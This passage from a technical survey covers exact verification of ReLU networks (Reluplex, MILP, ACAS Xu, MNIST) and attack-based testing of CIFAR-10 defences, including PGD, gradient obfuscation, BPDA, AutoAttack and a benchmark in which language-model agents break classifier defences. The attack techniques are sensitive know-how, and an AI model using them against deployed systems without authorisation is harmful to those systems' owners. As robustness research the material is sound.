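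The theorem describes how the effort grows over all possible networks, including ones built to encode a puzzle. It gives no running time for any particular query, and a trained network with 300 neurons may well be easy to verify. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights. Even after he adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to weights between −1 and 1, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network. He also states that this result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

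The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which limits the on/off patterns their neurons can produce. Fifty neurons that act directly on five inputs can produce at most about 2.4 million patterns, whereas fifty independent switches have about 10¹⁵. Most of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns therefore cannot occur for any input. This limit loosens quickly as inputs are added and is no help for an image classifier with thousands of inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), simple enumeration is already close to the best possible method in how its running time grows with the number of inputs.

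### Local robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, using one of the 45 networks, five arbitrary inputs and five L∞ budgets. These are the results for four of the inputs at the four larger budgets, with the running time in seconds:

| Input | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | violated, 135 | violated, 239 | violated, 24 | proven, 609 |
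| Point 2 | proven, 5,880 | proven, 1,167 | proven, 285 | proven, 57 |
| Point 3 | proven, 863 | proven, 436 | proven, 99 | proven, 53 |
| Point 5 | proven, 14,560 | proven, 4,344 | proven, 1,331 | proven, 221 |

At point 4 the largest safe budget lies between 0.025 and 0.05. All five points are robust at the smallest budget, 0.01.

Proofs take much longer at larger budgets because a larger neighbourhood leaves more neurons undecided. Point 5 took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. The points also differ a lot in how much change they tolerate, as expected, since some lie near a legitimate boundary between two advisories. A single budget for the whole input space would therefore be too strict in some places and too lenient in others. It is hard to say what the budgets mean for an aircraft, because Katz and colleagues do not explain how a budget of 0.1 translates into the inputs'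 units of feet, radians and feet per second.

### Two copies of the same network

Five points say little about the rest of the input space. Katz and colleagues therefore proposed a global variant, which limits how far any score may move between two nearby inputs in a region D:

for all x, y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and every class j: |s(x, j) − s(y, j)| ≤ t

To check the property, the solver receives two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input y, and linear constraints that keep the inputs within ε of each other. It then searches for a pair of inputs in D for which the two copies' scores for some class differ by more than t. If no such pair exists, the property holds throughout D.

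The property limits only how much the scores change, so the class is certain to stay the same only at inputs where the best score exceeds the second best by more than 2t. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* presents this as an advantage at the boundary between two classes, where nearby inputs need similar scores but not the same class. A user who needs a fixed class must also check the gap between the top two scores.

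Katz and colleagues could prove the global property only for small networks. The query doubles the network, so an ACAS Xu network would require 600 ReLUs and ten inputs. The large region D also slows the solver, because much of Reluplex's speed comes from neurons that a narrow input range fixes as active or inactive, and few are fixed over a large region. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* puts the limit at a few dozen neurons for global robustness, compared with several hundred for local robustness.

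The same paper suggests a compromise that needs only one copy. It keeps x fixed at a chosen point and limits how far the scores may move from their values there. With a budget of 0.018 on an ACAS Xu network, three of five points met a limit of 0.01 on the change in any score, four met 0.02 and all five met 0.03. The slowest of these proofs took 10.6 hours in sequence and 2.5 hours on five machines.

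### The same properties in 2026

ACAS Xu is now a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 queries, which cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. A verifier has 116 seconds per query, which keeps the whole set within six hours. In 2017, Reluplex was run on 171 queries, and the 166 it finished took about ten days in total.

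These figures don't measure the speed-up exactly. The 116 seconds is a time limit, not a running time, and a verifier that reaches it scores nothing for that query. The hardware has also changed, since most entrants in 2026 ran on machines with a graphics processor. The 15 additional queries apply properties 2, 3 and 4 to networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out, so a violation there may not be a fault in the network.

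Some of the old queries have become too easy to separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. A tool called Relusplitter makes them harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons, and the 2026 competition applied it to ACAS Xu queries, among others. The competition also included two new sets of 50 ACAS Xu queries each, named "isomorphic" and "monotonic". Both come only in the new version of the competition's file format, which Ladner and colleagues say can express properties that apply one network several times. The two-copy encoding of 2017 requires this feature, which the earlier format lacked.

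## Handwritten-digit classifiers and the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that when an attack searches for the nearest adversarial example, the true minimum distance is at most the distance the attack finds. Measuring the gap, if there is one, requires an exact method. Two papers from 2017 provided such methods and tested them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, stored as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1.

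### Closing in on the minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, called the Reluplex solver again and again with different budgets. They began with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for an image x′ in a chosen wrong class t by minimising

distance(x, x′) + c · max(0, best score of any class other than t − score of t)

The second term, weighted by c, is a penalty that disappears once class t has the highest score. The distance the attack reaches is an upper limit on the minimum, and the lower limit starts at 0. Each solver call tests a budget halfway between the two limits. If the solver finds an adversarial example, the upper limit drops, and if it proves that none exists, the lower limit rises. The search stops when the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

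Suppose the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.042 and the true minimum is 0.038. The solver finds no adversarial examples at budgets of 0.021, 0.0315 and 0.0368. It then finds them at 0.0394 and 0.0381, but not at 0.0374. After these six calls, the minimum is known to lie between 0.0374 and 0.0381.

The network had to be tiny for Reluplex to cope. It had three layers with 24 neurons in each and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues also trained a second version of it by adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. They picked ten test images and searched for the nearest image in each of the nine wrong classes, which makes 90 searches for each network and distance. (The nearest adversarial example of any class is the closest of an image's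 nine.)

They measured distance in L∞ and in L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex did not support L1, but an absolute value can be written as |v| = ReLU(2v) − v, so one extra ReLU per pixel was enough. These 784 additions slowed the solver badly. The table covers only the searches that finished:

| Network | Distance | Finished | Attack, average | True minimum, average | Average improvement |
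|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvements of the individual searches, so one cannot compute it from the two averages beside it. Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because six searches are too few. In the other rows the attack came fairly close to the optimum, but in many searches the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For an image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, the improvements ranged from 21% to 47%.

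The large gaps arose because gradient descent started off in a direction away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards the known optimum, the descent reached it. Random first steps did not help much, although a few random restarts were enough in the two-neuron example. If the attack did poorly on an image for one target class, it often did poorly for others, so ninety searches on ten images provide less evidence than ninety independent searches would.

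### What adversarial training achieved

Thirty-five of the L∞ searches finished on both networks, which allows a direct comparison. The average minimum rose from 0.039 on the ordinary network to 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, or from about 10 brightness levels out of 255 to about 42. That is a factor of 4.2. (Carlini and colleagues also call it an improvement of 423%, but 423% is the ratio of the two distances, and the increase is 323%.)

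This was a new kind of evidence for a defence, because a larger proven minimum also holds against future attacks. A defence can appear to work because current attacks are poorly suited to it, and Carlini and colleagues note that seven defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 had already turned out to be vulnerable. The attack's gap was also about 12% on both networks, so the training had not merely taught the network to resist that attack.

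The sample supports only a narrow claim because the 35 searches cover at most ten images and one small architecture. They also over-represent images that were easy to attack. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the searches that finished but about 0.078 in the 52 that timed out, so the factor of 4.2 mostly describes cases where the original network was weak. Across all 90 searches, the nearest known adversarial examples were at an average distance of 0.061 on the ordinary network and 0.203 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3, although many of those distances are only upper limits. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. The proofs also depend on Reluplex's rounded arithmetic.

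### A ReLU as four inequalities and a switch

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handed the problem to a general-purpose optimiser instead. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) accepts only linear constraints, but it allows some variables to be restricted to whole numbers. Take a neuron with input z and output a = ReLU(z), where z is certain to lie between l and u. If the neuron is undecided, with l negative and u positive, it needs a switch, a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

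a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·d

a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

With d = 0, the third line gives a ≤ 0, so a is 0, and the second line requires z ≤ 0. With d = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ z, so a equals z, and the first line requires z ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The optimiser can then search for a permitted image that the network misclassifies, or find the smallest distance at which such an image exists. For L∞, it finds this distance by minimising a variable e under the linear constraints e ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and e ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j. A single optimisation replaces the series of solver calls. Tjeng and colleagues report that this was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper.

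### Why tight ranges make the search fast

MILP solvers use branch and bound. They first let every d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into a linear program, and split on a switch only if solving that program does not settle the query. When d can be fractional, the third and fourth inequalities together let a be as high as the straight line that Ehlers drew above the ReLU.

At z = 0, the true output is 0 but that line has height −l·u / (u − l), so the error depends on l and u. The error is 1 in the two-neuron example, where l = −2 and u = 2, but only about 0.1 for l = −0.1 and u = 5. Several earlier MILP encodings used the same symmetric limit for both sides, which would turn the second range into −5 to 5 and raise the error to 2.5. Loose ranges also widen the ranges of neurons in later layers and leave more of those neurons undecided.

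Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges with interval arithmetic first, then used a slower linear program to refine a range only if the neuron's sign was still undetermined. They measured the effect of each choice on a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image) with 4,804 ReLUs, at a budget of 0.1. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image. Using linear programs from the start raised that to 7.8 seconds. Computing the ranges for all possible images, rather than for the neighbourhood of the given one, took 58 seconds per image and raised the average number of linear programs in the search from 2 to 650. Symmetric limits raised the time to 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent on computing the ranges.

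The number of undecided neurons therefore matters more than the size of the network. In the 4,804-ReLU network, which was trained to have a small provable worst-case error, only 121 neurons were undecided on average, and over 95% of the images needed no splitting. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds per image. The optimiser also saves work by ruling out classes whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest. It could not rule out any classes in a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, where the average time was 312 seconds.

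Small weights that have little influence on the answer can also slow the search. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in that network's first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, the share of undecided images fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proofs apply only to the modified network, which would have to be used in place of the original.

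### Exact robust accuracy on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues ran the verifier on the MNIST test set with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. In the table, "certified" training means training the network to minimise a provable upper bound on its worst-case error. "Not robust" includes images that the network misclassifies without any change. The PGD column gives the share of images that are not robust according to projected gradient descent, a gradient attack like the one Biggio and colleagues used.

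| Network | Training | ε | Proven robust | Not robust | Not robust, by PGD | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | certified | 0.1 | 95.62% | 4.38% | 4.11% | 0 | 3.5 |
| same design | certified | 0.2 | 89.32% | 10.68% | 9.54% | 0 | 7.3 |
| same design | certified | 0.3 | 74.21% | 25.79% | 22.70% | 0 | 5.1 |
| same design | certified | 0.4 | 51.02% | 48.98% | 39.22% | 0 | 5.1 |
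| same design | adversarial | 0.1 | 92.79% | 4.21% | 4.10% | 3.00% | 135.7 |
| Convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | certified | 0.1 | 97.26% | 2.73% | 2.62% | 0.01% | 46.3 |
| Two layers of 200 | adversarial | 0.1 | 90.26% | 9.74% | 9.03% | 0 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | certified | 0.1 | 69.19% | 14.36% | 11.51% | 16.45% | 312.4 |

The first row gives the first exact robust accuracy computed for an MNIST classifier under an L∞ budget of 0.1. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores. Before that, the best proof for this network had narrowed the share of non-robust images only to between 4.11% and 5.82%.

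PGD's almost perfect result in the first row includes images that the network mislabels even without a change, which inflates it. Among images that the network labels correctly but that a permitted change can make it mislabel, PGD found such a change for 89% at a budget of 0.1, 82% at 0.2, 79% at 0.3 and 57% at 0.4. Each budget has its own network, so the budget may not be the only reason for the decline.

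In most of the misses, the nearest adversarial example was only just inside the budget. This fits the gap that Carlini and colleagues measured, since an attack that overshoots the minimum by 12% fails at a fixed budget whenever the true minimum is more than about 89% of that budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the tested budget, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

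The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the verifier left only 0.31% of the images undecided, remarkably few for the time. But the network labelled 27% of unaltered photographs correctly, so the 22.4% of images proven robust are better evidence of the verifier's ability than of how robust useful classifiers are.

### Bounding the worst case from both sides

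A verifier can also stop short of the exact answer and report how far off it may be. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compute a lower and an upper bound on the lowest margin in the permitted region and split neurons until the two are close enough. The lower bound comes from a descendant of the linear bounds of Zhang and colleagues. For the upper bound they write each undecided neuron without a switch:

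z = p − q, a = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0

Since p·q = 0, at least one of p and q is zero, so a is again exactly ReLU(z). The product makes the problem nonlinear, and the optimiser may stop at a local minimum. Whatever point it finds is still a real input, so its margin is a valid upper bound. (In practice the optimiser tolerates a product slightly above zero.)

Li and colleagues tested the upper bound on a network with two layers of 50 neurons, using ten MNIST images and a budget of 0.1. On average, it was within 0.43 of the true lowest margin, while the best fast lower bound was 35.5 away. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two layers of 256 neurons, its average error was 0.003 at a budget of 0.03. With more than about 120 undecided neurons, MILP typically took around 100 times as long, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. On easier queries, MILP was sometimes faster.

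Their comparison with PGD is less convincing. They report that PGD produced an upper bound for only 42 of the 100 images, with an average error of 0.204. But they count a bound only when PGD finds an adversarial example, although the margin at any permitted input is a valid upper bound on the lowest margin. They also do not state PGD's settings, and its average running time was 0.002 seconds, so a longer attack with restarts might have done much better.

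### Budgets that count changed pixels

Under an L0 budget, a solver has to account for every possible choice of pixels, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking them one by one. From a linear lower bound on the margin, a verifier can calculate the most that each pixel could reduce the bound, then subtract the five largest reductions. If these are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and the bound starts at 1.5, the margin is at least 0.2 whichever five pixels the attacker picks.

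When the result is negative, FocusBranch splits the choices of pixels into groups. A group might contain every choice in which at least two of the five pixels come from a given set. The attacker can then no longer pick the five most damaging pixels freely, so the bound for each group is usually tighter. If a group contains only one choice of five pixels and is still undecided, FocusBranch uses the MILP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues to decide it.

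Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on up to 100 images each, with budgets of three to six pixels. They first excluded every image with a known adversarial example within the budget. The σ-zero attack had found most of these examples. They then proved 2,799 of the remaining 3,189 cases robust. At five pixels, they proved 641 of 740 cases robust, while the best earlier tool proved 375. Using MILP alone, they could not prove any case robust on the convolutional networks.

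These percentages exclude the images set aside, so they are not certified accuracies. One network with 512 neurons classified all 100 unmodified test images correctly. At three pixels, 10 of them had a known adversarial example and FocusBranch proved the other 90 robust. At six pixels, 54 had a known adversarial example, and FocusBranch proved 29 robust and left 17 undecided. Across all the networks, FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the remaining cases robust at three pixels, so the earlier searches, which included solver runs as well as attacks, had missed very few adversarial examples at that budget.

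### From small networks to large ones

Carlini and colleagues interpreted their result as support for Madry and colleagues' hypothesis that no attack is much stronger than those using only gradients. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) later provided similar evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It compared the shortest distance found by a pool of attacks with the exact distance computed by the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The two distances had a strong linear correlation for every architecture and training method tested, so one could estimate the exact distance from the attacks' results.

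All of this evidence comes from networks small enough for a solver to finish. Nobody can measure the gap on networks too large for exact methods, and the small networks give little basis for predicting it. The 12% average comes from one attack on two versions of one network, and PGD's success rate fell from 89% to 57% across networks of a single design. On a larger network, gradient descent might head in the wrong direction more or less often.

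A defence that hides gradients can make a gradient-based attack fail completely even when the true minimum distance is small, because it leaves the adversarial examples in place but removes the useful gradients that the attack relies on. Neither network in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues had such a defence.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing any new defence on a small network first, even if it is meant for large ones. A defence that barely increases the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example on MNIST probably won't work on photographs either. A solver can detect this weakness no matter how well the defence resists attacks. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a defence can work on a network with 24 neurons per layer and still fail on one that is thousands of times larger.

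## CIFAR-10 defences tested by attack

Most defences proposed for CIFAR-10 photographs use networks far too large for exact solvers, so researchers test them with attacks. For years, many published defences looked robust only because they were tested with weak attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches the permitted images for one with a high loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class c:

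loss(x) = −log(confidence in c at x)

For an L∞ budget ε and a step size α, PGD works as follows:

1. Start from a random image x′ within ε of the original x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 numbers of x′.
3. Add α to every number with a positive gradient and subtract α from every number with a negative one.
4. Project x′ back into the permitted region, by moving any number that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
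5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the classifier still labels x′ correctly, restart from another random image.

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each number separately. A small change δ raises the loss by about the sum of gⱼ·δⱼ, where g is the gradient. If no δⱼ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when each δⱼ is ε times the sign of gⱼ. With g = (3, 1) and ε = 0.1, the change (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by about 0.4, whereas a change proportional to the gradient, (0.1, 0.033), raises it by about 0.33.

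The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of this kind. PGD takes many smaller steps because the gradient changes along the way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives typical current settings of 20 or 100 steps of size ε/10, where the budget ε is 8/255. Each step moves a pixel value by 0.8 brightness levels, so 20 steps are just enough to cross the permitted range of 16 levels.

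### Training on the attack's output

Adversarial training uses the same search to build a defence. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimised the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over the weights: average over training images x of (max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(x′))

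Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts them to lower the loss on the resulting images. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists CIFAR-10 results for attacks with a budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack. The defended network of Madry and colleagues labels 87.14% of the unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under attack.

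Defended models typically lose accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The defended models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.92 points for the 41 models whose exact design had a published accuracy for ordinary training.

### Defences that hid their gradients

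Many other defences place an extra processing step before or inside the network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on hiding the gradient from the attacker, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. (A later paper that Carlini co-wrote puts the number of broken defences at eight.) Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not hide gradients, and their claims for it held up.

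The two-neuron classifier with c = 1.5 shows how hiding a gradient makes a classifier look robust when it is not. A gradient attack from (0.5, 0) reached the counterexample (1, 0). Suppose the owner rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before passing it to the network. Every x1 between 0.375 and 0.625 becomes 0.5, so the margin stays at 0.5 around the starting point. Its gradient there is zero, so the attack never moves, and the owner reports that the defence withstood it.

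But (1, 0) is still a permitted input, and rounding changes neither it nor its margin of −0.5. Inputs with a negative margin still cover about 8% of the square, so 57 random tests would have a 99% chance of finding one. If a gradient attack fails where random tests succeed, the attack is flawed.

Athalye and colleagues got around such steps with a substitution called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the complete classifier, including rounding, but computes the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. At (0.5, 0) this restores the gradient of the undefended network, and the attack reaches (1, 0) as before. The gradient is approximate, but any counterexample is genuine because the attacker checks the final input on the complete classifier.

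One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, worked much like rounding. It replaced each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones that changed only when the value crossed a threshold. Other defences processed the image with random steps, so the gradient differed on every run. An attacker can counter these by averaging the gradient over many runs.

Increasing the perturbation budget exposes many faulty attacks. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace any image with one from another class, so a working attack should succeed every time. If accuracy stays above zero as the budget grows, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist.

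### Attacks designed for one defence

BPDA is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence under test. After 2018 it became common for people proposing a defence to try such attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences that had been evaluated this way and broke all of them. They had chosen these defences as instructive examples, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail.

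The k-Winners-Take-All defence replaces the network's ReLUs with a function that keeps each layer's k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the k largest, making the output jump. The gradient exists at almost every point, but it describes the output only up to the next jump, which the attack's next step may cross. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a more useful slope by measuring how the output changed at many random points nearby. They reduced accuracy under attack to 0.16% on a network that combined k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training.

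Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They note that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so they tend to break eight or more in each attack paper. A weak defence can therefore go unchallenged for a long time because nobody has a reason to attack it.

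### Four attacks in a fixed order

Adaptive attacks require an expert to study each defence, and two experts may design attacks of very different strength. In RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a web page from around the end of 2020, the maintainers count more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches work. They wanted a test that anyone could run on every model with the same settings, so they chose AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had published that year. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

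The first attack, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps. When the loss stops improving, it returns to the best image so far and halves the step size. This removes a common source of error, because a step size that works on one model can fail on another.

APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss. The usual loss has a weakness that the dog picture with scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2 can illustrate. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's answers, but it reduces the confidence in "cat" to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD stops. APGD-DLR uses a ratio instead:

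−(score of c − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the dog picture, this loss is −0.3/3.9 = −0.077, and the multiplication leaves it unchanged at −300/3,900. AutoAttack's standard version targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn with a variant of this loss.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards that surface while staying close to the original image. If the adversarial example it finds lies within ε of the original, the image is not robust.

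The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it. It changes the colours of randomly placed square patches and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. This random search needs thousands of tries per image and often finds fewer errors than a good gradient attack.

RobustBench also restricts which models it accepts. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, its answers must not involve randomness, and it must not run an optimisation of its own for each input. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

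### What the fixed set missed

In a copy of the RobustBench table from 2 April 2026, the top entry at 8/255 labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained a very large network with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it first. Around the end of 2020, the best accuracy under AutoAttack was 65.87%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the leading model labels 1,997 of them correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly under AutoAttack.

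The table gives each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. The two figures differ most for defences that add or replace a component. Four of the defences add a component to a model that has its own entry, so readers can see whether the component helped. CIFAR-100, in the third row, is a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes.

| Component and original model | Original model, lowest known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
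|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the fourth-placed model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on an older model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, every component appears to help by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under the stronger attacks, every modified model scores lower than the original. This removes the evidence that the components help. It does not prove that they do harm, because the originals' figures are also only upper limits.

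MeanSparse reduces the variation of a network's internal values around their average. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, the substitution from 2018. The leaderboard has a column that flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, but MeanSparse is not flagged. To attack the Neural ODE block, which adjusts the internal values by solving a differential equation, the attackers generated adversarial examples on the original model and fed them to the modified one. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks and has no step in which someone examines the defence to see what has changed.

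Outdated figures can also stay in use. In July 2026, Bunzel still called the MeanSparse version of the leading model the most robust and gave its accuracy under attack as 75.28%.

Small departures from the protocol also matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its accuracy figures are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. For comparison, the leaderboard's fourth and fifth entries are only 0.38 points apart.

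### Language-model agents as attackers

AutoAdvExBench measures how close language models are to designing adaptive attacks on their own, which would spare testers the choice between a fixed set of attacks and weeks of expert work. An agent, a language model that can run code and read the results, receives a defence's source code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within a fixed budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

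The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers for defences with public code and chose 211 that differed enough from one another. They got the code from 46 of these papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences to make them as easy to analyse as possible.

The agent works through four tasks. It first gets the defence to run on an image, then makes the whole computation differentiable so that it has a gradient. Next it tries a single gradient step to see whether the direction is useful, and finally it extends that step to a full PGD attack. The numbers of research implementations that got through each task were as follows:

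| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence | 15 of 51 | 31 of 51 |
| Obtain a gradient | 12 | 22 |
| Succeed with one step | 8 | 13 |
| Break the defence with PGD | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences (75%) but only about 13% of the research implementations. (The paper is inconsistent on the second figure. Six of 51 is 12%, and a caption gives nine of 51, or 17%.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the research implementations (21%) but fewer of the simplified defences (54%).

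Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. When the agent got a gradient that pointed in a useless direction, it never found the correct fix. In one case, for a step that had no gradient, it invented one that just added up the pixels.

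The 13% also understates the agent's success, because some of the defences are partly robust and may be impossible to break by this definition. One is TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The leaderboard's TRADES model labels 84.92% of unaltered images correctly. Under AutoAttack it labels 53.08% correctly, which is well over half its accuracy on unaltered images, so an agent that matched the best human attacks would still fail to "break" it.

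In the July 2025 conference version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the research implementations. A combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%, respectively. These results only cover models up to mid-2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

Even the early agents sometimes did better than a fixed set of attacks would suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network from 85.0% to 2.0%. On the leaderboard's k-Winners-Take-All network, a different one, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, and many restarts of Square Attack helped lower that to 7.40%.

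### How far to trust an attack-tested figure

Unlike any solver, attack testing works on every classifier that runs, however large, and lets anyone check the results by rerunning them on a model downloaded from RobustBench. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the logs of the AutoAdvExBench attacks for each defence and agent, so readers can also see why an attack failed.

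The resulting accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the test does not measure the gap between them. Broken defences show that this gap can be very large, but the risk of a large gap depends heavily on the kind of defence. For eleven adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the original evaluation had added another gradient attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack, which lowered the accuracy by at most 0.13 points. For defences with unusual components, such as k-Winners-Take-All, MeanSparse and the Neural ODE block, further attacks lowered it by between 2 and 11 points.

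AutoAttack probably lowers the accuracy of a plain adversarially trained network about as far as any similar attack could. If a defence has a new component, AutoAttack's figure is weak evidence of robustness until somebody has designed an attack against that component. Even for plain networks, agreement between gradient attacks is limited evidence, because they may all miss the same adversarial examples, as PGD's misses on the handwritten-digit networks suggest. Most leaderboard entries show the same figure for AutoAttack and for the lowest known accuracy, but this may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

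Few of these models have a proof that would supply the missing lower limit on robust accuracy. The leaderboard lists a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% for one network, which was trained to be verifiable. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leading model.

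## Black-box models tested with a surrogate and a solver

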